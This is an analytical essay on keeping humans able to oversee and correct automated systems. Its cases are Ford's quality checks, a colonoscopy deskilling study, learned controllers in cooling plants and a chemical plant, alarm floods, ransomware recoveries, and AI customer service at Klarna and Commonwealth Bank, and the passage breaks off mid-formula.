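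Many headlines simplified the story to Ford firing its engineers, replacing them with AI and then rehiring them, including Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* and FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* even attributes 94 recalls to the supposed replacement.

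Ford's own wording doesn't support this. The company said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", according to Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. According to SupplyChainBrain, many of them were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford (2026) puts the number of veterans it hired at roughly 300, possibly because that figure excludes promotions. None of these accounts gives the number who had worked for Ford before.

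The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) notes that Poon was vague about why experienced engineers had left. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but this doesn't show that it dismissed any of the 350 to make room for AI. The reason for leaving also matters less than the headlines suggest, because an engineer who retires takes as much knowledge with her as one who loses her job.

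### What the cameras check

Ford uses two camera systems to inspect vehicles during assembly. AiTriz analyses live video, and MAIVS (Mobile AI Vision System) takes still pictures with smartphones. MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision*, a trade article without named sources, reports that AiTriz looks for misaligned brackets, misplaced connectors and parts that workers have not pushed fully into place. The article reports just over 30 AiTriz stations and nearly 700 MAIVS stations, while WardsAuto (2026) reports more than 1,000 MAIVS workstations in North America alone.

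WardsAuto also describes how MAIVS works. The workstation first identifies the vehicle and its configuration. The phone then photographs one area, such as an electrical connector, and a model Ford trained on good and bad images returns a pass or a fail. If the connector fails, the system logs the fault, an operator pushes the connector into place where possible, and a process coach at the station clears the vehicle. Ford can also stop the line. At its Hangzhou plant, a fail does this automatically, according to an article by Ford (2026). A connector that takes one second to fix at the station can take several hours to repair once the vehicle is complete.

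The system therefore calls in a person only when the phone fails a connector. When the phone passes one, the vehicle moves on unless a worker happens to notice a problem. Ford has in effect delegated the passes to the phone while keeping people in charge of the fails. A false alarm takes a moment of an operator's attention, and she sees at once that it was false. But if the phone passes a loose connector, nobody at that station has any reason to look at it again.

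The published figures have the same gap, because they don't show how many faults MAIVS missed. By WardsAuto's account, the system has made 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 issues, or about one in 375. Ford claims 99.9 percent accuracy for models trained on only 15 to 30 sample images, but when defects are rare, a system can miss all of them and still be highly accurate. In Hangzhou, MAIVS checked 840,000 components and found nearly 100 potential defects, about one in 8,400. If those were all the defects, a device that passed every component without inspecting it would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. To judge the cameras, Ford needs to know what share of real defects they catch, and it can only learn this by finding the missed ones another way.

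### Reviewing the design before production

Even a perfect camera would miss design faults, because it only checks whether workers assembled a part correctly. In October 2026 Ford recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators whose front passenger seat could move without anyone touching the controls. Daily Voice's *Crash, Injury Risks Prompt Several Ford Recalls Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that residue on a touchscreen could trigger the movement. A camera could have confirmed that the seat and screen were in place, but this would not have stopped the seat from moving. To prevent the fault, someone had to consider residue on the touchscreen while Ford was still designing the controls.

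The veterans mostly work at this earlier stage. Ford describes them as "internal auditors", though some headlines called them inspectors. They run mandatory weekly design reviews and look for possible failures before blueprints reach the factory. They have time to examine designs because they have no daily production schedule to meet. They also train younger engineers and rework the AI tools. Ford has hired people to inspect finished work too, adding 203 inspectors at its Kentucky Truck Plant for the 2026 Expedition, along with six times as many AI-powered inspection tools as for the previous year's launch.

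The cameras are probably not the main systems that disappointed Ford. The three years of hiring began around mid-2023, but MVPro Media reports that Ford introduced MAIVS in early 2024 and AiTriz at the end of that year. Ford had worked with IBM on visual inspection since 2020, so an earlier version may have played some part. But Poon's remark about design requirements suggests that the larger problem lay in design.

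### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Ford's executives attributed the problem to its AI tools not having learned what its experienced engineers knew. The engineers had built up this knowledge over several generations of vehicles, and much of it was undocumented. TechSpot reports that when they left, it was not in the data Ford used to train its systems.

Suppose the written requirements state how much vibration a connector must withstand. An engineer who worked on earlier models remembers a similar connector that met this requirement but came loose after two winters because road salt had damaged the clip, so she asks for a different clip. A tool that checks only the written requirements finds that the connector meets them all. A younger engineer who checks the same list reaches the same conclusion, so he sees no reason to reject the design, although he has the formal authority to do so.

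His approval adds very little, because he knows nothing about the connector that isn't already in the tool. At Ford, people who had left had some of the knowledge that could have corrected the tools. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about automated plants.

A firm may not notice this loss for years, and quality may even appear to improve in its own records. Suppose a year's designs contain 20 serious faults. Software finds 8, engineers find another 9, and 3 reach customers. After the engineers leave, the software still finds 8, but 12 reach customers. Recorded faults fall from 17 to 8, which looks like better design work, but customers will eventually discover four times as many faults as before.

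Customers take a long time to discover faults. In January 2026 Ford recalled Escapes from as early as the 2013 model year because of a fire risk, according to The News Wheel's *7.4 Million Ford Vehicles Already Recalled in 2026* (2026). Galhotra describes recalls as a "lagging indicator" for this reason. The saving on an engineer's salary, by contrast, appears in the accounts within a month. A manager who compares costs and recorded faults a year after the engineers left could reasonably conclude that the firm hadn't needed them.

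Ford can repair the damage by hiring veterans only while they are still available. Rosenholtz suspects that Ford is using them to train their own replacements, since they are passing on their knowledge to the AI tools. That could work for faults they have seen before, but new vehicles bring new kinds of fault. Electric cars, for example, have more wiring and connectors to inspect. Somebody has to keep learning from the new faults, because software trained on what today's veterans know won't do this by itself. Ford says it is also "teaching the next generation to prevent problems before they ever start". The weekly reviews could help with this if younger engineers have to find faults themselves instead of watching veterans do it. Ford has not published evidence on how well the younger engineers learn.

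### Did the veterans improve quality?

Ford's best evidence is the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the market research company J.D. Power, in which it ranked first among mainstream brands. The study measures problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford scored 152 (JD Power, 2026), which it says is 41 fewer problems than in 2025. That implies a 2025 score of 193, when the average for all brands was 192.

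| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: problems per 100 vehicles | 193 | 152 |
| All brands: problems per 100 vehicles | 192 | 175 |
| Ford: number of recalls | 153 | 51 by late June |
| Ford: vehicles recalled | nearly 13 million | 13.5 million by July |

The whole industry improved by 17 problems, so Ford improved by about 24 more than the industry did. This is still a large gain, but the veterans may not have caused it. In 2023 Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader. Over the past few years it has replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in these areas. It also brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and it attributes a 30 percent fall in launch problems to this change. For software quality, it set up a 40-person team and added more than 100,000 automated tests.

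The details of the improvement make it even harder to credit the veterans alone. Ford's largest gain was in infotainment, the screens and phone connections in the car, and the company attributes this to better software. Experienced hardware engineers may have helped, but the new software team and its tests are a more direct explanation. J.D. Power also counts features that owners find awkward to use, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement. A 90-day survey can't detect a clip that fails after two winters, the kind of fault an experienced engineer would be most likely to foresee.

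Recalls cover longer periods but are just as difficult to interpret. Ford's 153 recalls in 2025 were more than twice the previous record for any carmaker. Ford has issued fewer recalls in 2026, but the number of vehicles affected has not fallen and had reached 13.5 million by July, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026). One software fault in trailer lights accounts for almost 4.4 million of these. Galhotra expects recalls to decline with newer vehicles but gives no date, and the Navigators with the moving seats are from the 2025 to 2027 model years. More recalls can mean worse cars, but a firm that searches harder for faults will also issue more recalls for a while. Ford said in 2025 that it was deliberately searching harder, after a federal fine and a consent order over its recall procedures.

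Ford told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that AI was very important to the gains and that it needed AI "in tandem with deep technical expertise". The company is also still expanding the camera inspections. Its executives' admission of error makes their account of what went wrong more credible, although the admission is easier to make now that Ford has replaced so many of the leaders involved. Their account of the recovery has weaker support because Ford has no comparison group of vehicles that went through the same changes without the veterans' reviews, whereas Zalando could compare products with and without overrides.

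### A measured decline among colonoscopists

Ford's experience also leaves open whether people who stay in their jobs become worse at them when they work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They examined four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The doctors then used the software in some examinations but not in others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

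Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed when the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the doctors' workload had risen sharply, from 795 examinations in the first three-month period to 1,382 in the second. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. This objection gets some support from the examinations that used AI, in which doctors found adenomas 25.3 percent of the time, also below the original rate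 even with the software's help. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen by more than the software could make up for, or the busier period or a different mix of patients had lowered the rates both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point one out, and searched less actively when it was off. In that case, their performance might recover quickly without AI, whereas a loss of skill would take longer to reverse. The researchers would have needed to follow the doctors after removing the software to find out which explanation was right.

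The decline became visible only because the centres still performed some examinations without AI. A patient doesn't notice a missed adenoma at the time, just as the buyer of a new car doesn't notice a weak clip. Ford could make a similar comparison by having engineers review a random sample of designs before seeing the tools' results, and recording which faults the engineers and the tools each found.

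## Industrial plants: automatic control and manual takeover

An operator in an industrial plant can override a single decision by an automatic controller, for example by closing a valve that it has opened, but she has to judge that decision first. She can also stop the controller and let a simpler one take over. For this she only needs to suspect that something is wrong and know that the replacement works. If the plant's computer systems fail altogether, she needs a manual fallback to keep the plant producing. This demands much more of her, because she loses the information in the computers as well as their decisions.

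Human control is easier to maintain in industrial plants because errors can show up quickly. A gauge can show within minutes that a controller has overfilled a tank, whereas a loose connector missed by a camera at Ford may go unnoticed for months.

### How a cooling controller makes a decision

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Google then let the software control the cooling directly under the operators' supervision, so they no longer approved each change beforehand.

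Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar system in more detail. Reinforcement learning means that a program learns from the results of its actions which ones bring the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use. The system ran the chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It makes a new decision every five minutes:

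1. It reads 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running.
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including each chiller's target temperature and the number of pumps. It leaves out any combination that breaks one of 59 limits on the settings.
3. Ten neural networks predict how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and how it would affect readings that are subject to another 24 limits.
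4. The system discards combinations that it expects to break one of these limits. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.
5. The building's own management system checks whether the chosen settings are safe and can change them before it passes them to the equipment.

The networks start from different random values, so they disagree most about situations that they have seldom seen. The system uses this disagreement as a safety margin. If μ is their average prediction for a reading, σ the standard deviation of their predictions and u the upper limit, a combination survives only if

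μ + σ ≤ u.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7 degrees Celsius. If the networks predict 6.8 degrees on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum is 6.9 and the system keeps the combination. If the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.3, the sum is 7.1 and the system discards it.

In about one cycle out of 20, or around 14 times a day, the system tries a promising combination of settings whose effects are less certain, to learn from the result. These experiments must stay within the same limits, but an operator who sees an odd setting may find it hard to tell whether it is an experiment or a mistake.

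### Handing control back to simpler rules

By default, the building ran on its older controller, which followed fixed rules that engineers had written from experience and basic physics. The learned system took over only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if the system broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible settings. Its developers and Trane, which provided the building management system, could also switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Somebody at Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. In Google's data centres, operators can similarly leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules take over.

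These rules make it much easier for a person to intervene, because she doesn't have to know why a setting is wrong or which of 100,000 combinations would be better. A needless intervention also does little harm, since the building stays cool and loses only some of the energy savings until the system resumes.

Luo and colleagues measured these savings by alternating daily between the two controllers for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. The learned system used 9 percent less energy at the campus and 13 percent less at the mixed-use building. Gamble and Gao report a larger saving of around 30 percent at Google's data centres, but they compare it with past performance, so other changes could have contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement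 Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two building trials as evidence from field experiments rather than from a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, but this matters little to an operator who wants to switch the controller off.

Alternating the controllers also gave the staff recent evidence that the old rules still worked, because those rules ran every other day. A building that used the learned system all year would lose this regular test, and its staff might discover a fault in the old controller only when they needed it.

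The limits were harder to get right than the switch. Facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the system with no permissible settings. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues found several of these problems by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the limits. The comparison revealed limits that were too strict because they visibly blocked sensible decisions. A missing limit is more dangerous because nothing reveals it until the controller does something a manager would have forbidden if she had thought of it. Ford had the same difficulty with its undocumented engineering knowledge.

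Even a correct decision can look wrong to the person supervising it. In one case, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor in the main water pipe, where the limit was 45. The system learned to set the chiller to 47, which produced water at 45 in the pipe. An operator who didn't know about the faulty calibration would see a setting 2 degrees above the limit and might reasonably lower it. The old rules make this mistake harmless, but the operator would need to understand the sensors to avoid it.

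### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, has given a learned controller a task that its operators used to do by hand. At its plant in Yokkaichi, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady, and using as much waste heat as possible saves steam. Conventional automatic controllers could not do both, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

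ENEOS and its supplier Yokogawa introduced the controller gradually. They trained it on a simulation of the plant, and engineers retrained it whenever they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, it recommended valve settings and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which are devices that automatically block or shut down equipment in a dangerous state.

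The first trial of direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. An operator adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made 3,360 adjustments. Nobody took over manually, and the column made no substandard product. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, during which the outside temperature varied by around 40 degrees Celsius. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control, and ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. In 2026 Sakura said the controller had been running for more than four years without problems related to the model.

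These results come from the companies that built and bought the controller, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The steam comparison is also weaker than the one in the cooling experiments, because ENEOS did not alternate between the AI and its operators under similar conditions. The controller's long routine use is better evidence that it works, since a chemical company would have little reason to keep one that regularly spoiled its product.

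In Yokogawa's customer report, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned him during the 35-day trial to ask if it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant's staff regarded stopping it as simple, but the operators still wanted permission. In this case they lost nothing by leaving it on, but in an emergency a phone call could use up the time they needed. The law requires a stop function for some AI systems, but that function does not help an operator who thinks she has to ask before using it.

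The operators have since become comfortable with the controller, and one of the plant's staff now puts its reliability at 100 percent. Their fallback is more fragile than the one in the cooling systems, where an automatic controller takes over the whole job. Conventional automation could never handle the two valves at Yokkaichi well, so if the AI is stopped, people have to adjust them again. An operator who joined in 2024 may never have done this for a full shift. ENEOS is also losing experienced staff to retirement, which its managers give as one reason for wanting automation. The regular manual practice that Bainbridge suggested would use some extra steam, but it would show whether newer operators had learned the task.

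### Why takeover works in these plants

The time between decisions explains much of this. The cooling systems decide every five minutes and the operators at Yokkaichi used to act every 15, so a person who has lost track of the process (the out-of-the-loop problem) has some time to catch up.

Operators can also measure most of what matters. A column's liquid level or a pipe's temperature shows whether the process is within its limits, whatever the controller predicted. The measurement can be wrong, as the chiller's sensor was, but it doesn't depend on the controller's evaluation of its own decision. A shop has no comparable instrument for detecting wrongly refused refunds.

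Finally, people nearby whose job is to watch the process can switch to another method of control without shutting the plant down. Operators would hesitate much longer to stop the AI if doing so also stopped the cooling or the distillation. But all these advantages depend on an operator being able to find the few readings that matter among everything the plant reports.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

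On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed production at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, flammable liquid escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously. The refinery used conventional automation, not a learned controller, and its operators had the time and authority to shut the process down.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives one cause of the accident as a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid therefore built up where it should have drained away. The summary also criticises the screens for not giving operators an overview of the process, so they had to work out for themselves how individual readings fitted together.

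According to HSE's full investigation report, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had spent ten seconds on an alarm, together they could have handled 132, less than half. They would have had no time to look for the cause, since ten seconds is barely enough to read and acknowledge an alarm.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. It develops because each alarm makes sense by itself. An alarm for high pressure in one vessel, for example, protects against a real danger and rarely sounds in normal operation. But a single blockage can raise the pressure in one vessel, lower the flow to the next and upset the temperature in a third, setting off dozens of alarms. Most of the messages then reach the operator when she has the least time to read them. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms to spare operators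 constant watching, but at Milford Haven there were too many alarms for the operators to follow.

HSE also found that the refinery tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down. This was partly a failure of judgement, but the alarms made it worse by presenting the emergency as hundreds of separate problems. An operator who is busy correcting one reading after another has little chance to conclude that she should stop the whole unit. Automatic exits like those in the cooling systems can help because they don't require anyone to reach that conclusion. But they rely on correct measurements, and a system that used the false valve reading could also have failed.

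### Norsk Hydro without its computers

In the early hours of 19 March 2019, ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, affecting 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries, according to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*. Ransomware is malicious software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. The attack tested whether Hydro could operate without its systems. It was not an error by an automated decision-maker, so it provides no evidence about whether Hydro's software made good decisions or whether employees could have corrected bad ones.

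The result differed greatly from one part of the company to another. Hydro (2019) published this overview a week after the attack:

| Business area | Production on 26 March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded Solutions | 70–80 percent of normal overall |

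Extruded Solutions presses aluminium through shaped openings to make parts such as window frames. Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* reports that the overall figure excluded its Building Systems unit, which was still almost at a standstill.

The hydropower plants were unaffected because Norwegian regulations require their control systems to be separate from the company's other computers. The smelters lost some systems, but workers kept them running by hand. Smelters make large amounts of metal continuously, whereas an extrusion plant makes different shapes for different customers, so without their systems its workers may know how to run a press but not what to make. Hydro's finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical issue was finding customers' orders and the recipes for fulfilling them, according to BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the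 crucial role of technology* (2019).

The sales manager at one extrusion plant, in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the computer system, so he printed out all the orders every Monday morning and put them in a ring binder. The ransomware attack came on a Tuesday, when the printouts were a day old, and the plant carried on almost as normal. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, reports that employees elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for customer data.

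Other plants had to improvise order systems. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes one plant where staff asked customers to text their orders or send them to private email accounts. Staff used old computers from storage to print the orders, and salespeople in safety gear carried the sheets to the workers. In Britain, technical staff drew plans with pencil and ruler. Hydro also called in retired employees and took old manuals out of filing cabinets. As at Ford, this was possible only because people who knew the old methods were still available.

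Working this way was expensive. Hydro estimated that it lost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner in the first full week, mostly in Extruded Solutions, and later put the total cost at around 800 million. The lost output is harder to determine. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* reports that Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the quarter, 8 percent less than the 362,000 tonnes of a year earlier. Hydro had planned for somewhat lower sales before the attack, so the attack caused only part of this fall. But it affected only the last 13 of the quarter's 90 days, so the quarterly figure understates the disruption during those days.

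### Asahi: breweries that could not ship

After a ransomware attack on 29 September 2025, the Japanese brewer Asahi suspended orders and shipments in Japan, and its six breweries there stopped production. Employees began to process orders by hand, and the breweries restarted on 2 October, but shipments took much longer to return to normal.

A brewery makes large amounts of the same few products, so it is more like a smelter than a plant that makes custom window frames. This did not protect Asahi, because the warehouse soon fills up when nobody can order or deliver the beer. Product variety therefore explains only part of the difference between Hydro's smelters and its extrusion plants. A firm also has to be able to do without the systems that connect production to its customers.

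A firm's test of its manual fallback should cover ordering and shipping as well as production. If Asahi only practised running its brewing equipment by hand, it could pass the test and still be unable to sell any beer. A realistic exercise would start with a customer phoning in an order and end with a loaded lorry leaving the warehouse.

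## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: customer service handed to AI and partly taken back

Customer service has no equivalent of a plant's gauges, so the first person to notice a wrong answer is usually the customer, who may complain, call again or quietly leave. Two companies found out how hard these errors are to see from the inside. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave most of its customer chats to an AI assistant in 2024 and began recruiting people for the work again in 2025. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August. Both companies still automate routine enquiries.

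### Klarna's claims of February 2024

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. On 27 February 2024, a month after launching an AI assistant built on an OpenAI model, it published results that OpenAI also presents. Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries and were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve its profit by an estimated 40 million dollars that year. Fortune (2024) reported that this apparent success had already changed how the company hired.

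None of these figures comes from audited accounts, and the figure of 700 agents depends on how Klarna converted chats into working hours. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or about 3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, much less than the 11 minutes. Both figures can be right if agents used to handle several chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting. The assistant may also have received simpler questions, which would explain some of the time saved.

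The company's annual accounts give a less dramatic picture. Fintech Takes (2025) took these costs from Klarna's F-1, the document a foreign company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States:

| Year | Customer service and operations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −$47 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | −$37 million |

Klarna's costs fell more before the assistant existed than afterwards. The claim of 40 million dollars could still be true, because Klarna's sales volume grew by 27 percent over the two years, and without the assistant its costs might have stopped falling or risen. But costs were already dropping quickly for other reasons, so the accounts can't show how much of the saving in 2024 came from AI.

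### Lower quality and renewed hiring in 2025

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organising customer service, which had lowered quality. He also said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Klarna began hiring for what he called an "Uber type" workforce, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the same publication that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. By her account, Klarna had also laid off employees with institutional knowledge, much as Ford lost engineers who knew things nobody had written down.

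Klarna nevertheless claimed in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the rollout. An average can hide a decline of the kind Leggett describes. Suppose two-thirds of chats are simple and one-third are complicated. Before the assistant is introduced, 85 percent of customers with simple questions are satisfied, and 80 percent of those with complicated ones. Afterwards, the first figure rises to 90 because answers come faster, and the second falls to 70. Overall satisfaction stays at 83.3 percent.

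In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson said the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82 percent and had reduced repeat issues by 25 percent. Klarna may have been repeating the assistant's first-month results from February 2024. The first and last figures are the same, and the fall in response time reported then, from 11 minutes to 2, is 82 percent.

By November 2025, the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved 60 million dollars, according to Siemiatkowski. He gave these unaudited figures in connection with quarterly results. In the same quarter, customer service and operations cost 50 million dollars, up from 42 million a year earlier. But active users had increased by 32 percent to 114 million, so the cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44. This fits Klarna's claim of savings, though a growing company often spends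 less per customer even without AI.

The return to human staff was limited. Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that, partly because of these efficiency gains, he did not believe hiring was "the right approach at this point in time". Klarna wanted people to be available to customers who needed them, but it also continued to invest in the assistant. Its financial highlights for the third quarter of 2026 list 122 million active consumers, an adjusted operating profit of 21 million dollars and a net loss of 65 million (Klarna, 2026). They include no measure of customer service, so they don't show whether the renewed hiring restored its quality.

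Siemiatkowski always had the authority to change course, but he publicly acknowledged the problem only after about 15 months. He saw the savings in a single dollar figure, while the harm was spread across many conversations, and most of the people who could have recognised a poor answer were customers.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and 2,000 calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank linked 45 of them to a new voice bot on its customer inquiries line. Crozier (2025) explains in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bot triages incoming calls. The bank told the union that AI was reducing the number of calls reaching its staff.

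The sources disagree on whether the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports a claim that it had, while The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) describes this as a reduction the bank expected. Employees reported that calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the same, and adds that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union also says the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

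On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take a redundancy payment. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

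The bank and its staff could both have been right about the bot. Suppose it handles 2,000 calls a week that employees used to answer, but customers make 3,000 more calls a week than before. Employees then answer 1,000 more calls a week, and a manager who looks only at the number of avoided calls would miss that increase. That number is also partly an estimate, because a customer who gives up on the bot and rings again the next day can be counted first as an avoided call and then as new demand.

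This is the most plausible explanation of how management lost track of the workload, and it fits what the managers reportedly admitted. Outsiders can't confirm it without the bank's weekly call figures. Even if calls did fall by 2,000 a week, that was a small reduction for 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took 51 minutes. Breaks, leave and time between calls reduce that figure, but probably not to the length of an ordinary call to a bank.

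Others in the bank had the missing information, since anyone who approved overtime or sent a team leader to the phones knew that the employees were struggling. Under the four conditions of control, the employees had noticed and understood the mistake but had no authority to correct it. They needed a union and a tribunal to reach people who did. This worked within about four weeks, and the bank still had the 45 employees, whereas Klarna had to recruit people after letting others go.

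The bank kept automating after the reversal. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without help from an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* carried a Bloomberg report that the bank had shed hundreds of chat workers, saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Many were contractors at a call centre outside Johannesburg, whose employer's contract with the bank had been reduced. The bank said it had added more than 140 roles at Australian call centres over the previous six months, so it had moved some human service to the phone lines while automating the chats.

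### The cases that remain for staff

Counting calls avoided is misleading for another reason, which is that software takes the easy ones first. Suppose 320 of the online shop's 400 daily refund requests are easy and take a clerk 3 minutes each, and the other 80 are hard and take 13. The shop then lets software handle 300 of the easy ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the clerks | 400 | 100 |
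| Share that are hard | 20% | 80% |
| Average time per request | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Total working time | 33.3 hours | 18.3 hours |

The software has removed 75 percent of the requests but only 45 percent of the work. If the manager cuts the clerks' hours by 75 percent, they have 8.3 hours for 18.3 hours of work. She may also conclude that they have slowed down, because their average time per request has more than doubled, although they work as fast as before.

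Figures from Brink's Home Security are consistent with this. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company used AI to reduce its calls by about two-thirds but only halved its call centre workforce, from about 800 to 400. Each remaining employee therefore took about a third fewer calls. The calls may have become longer. Brink's also relied largely on people leaving of their own accord, which takes time, so it may have had more staff than it needed for a while.

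Easy questions, such as those about account balances and changed bookings, also helped new clerks learn the job. Companies are cutting this work, often called tier one, and expect to keep people who can manage complicated cases. Matt Comyn, Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, wrote in May 2026 that some career paths would "steepen" as people used AI to take on complex work sooner, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. He thought this would create opportunities but be demanding for everyone. A firm could limit the loss of skills by giving beginners some easy cases that the software could have handled.

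### How a case gets to a person

When software answers customers by itself, escalation is the main way for an employee to correct it before the customer gives up. A company can write a rule that sends certain cases to an employee, such as any refund above 200 euros or any message that mentions an injury. Such a rule is predictable, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought of.

The software can also pass a case to a person when it estimates that its answer may be wrong. This helps with unclear questions, but it fails when the software rates a wrong answer as reliable, for instance because it was given last year's returns policy and finds a clear answer there. A customer who has the current policy may notice the error and ask for a person, but she has to find out how to ask and be willing to wait. A customer who doesn't know that the answer is wrong has no reason to ask.

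A clerk who takes over a case from the software can continue where it stopped if she receives the full conversation, the order and a record of what the software has already tried. If she receives nothing, she has to ask the customer to explain everything again. Many systems could give her a short summary, which is quick to read but is written by the same software that failed to solve the problem. If the software misread a complaint about a double charge as a request to return the goods, the summary may repeat the mistake, and the clerk will begin by explaining how to send back a parcel. She therefore needs the customer's own words and enough time to read them.

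How readily the software should escalate depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and H the cost of having a clerk handle the case. If the clerk gets it right, escalation pays when

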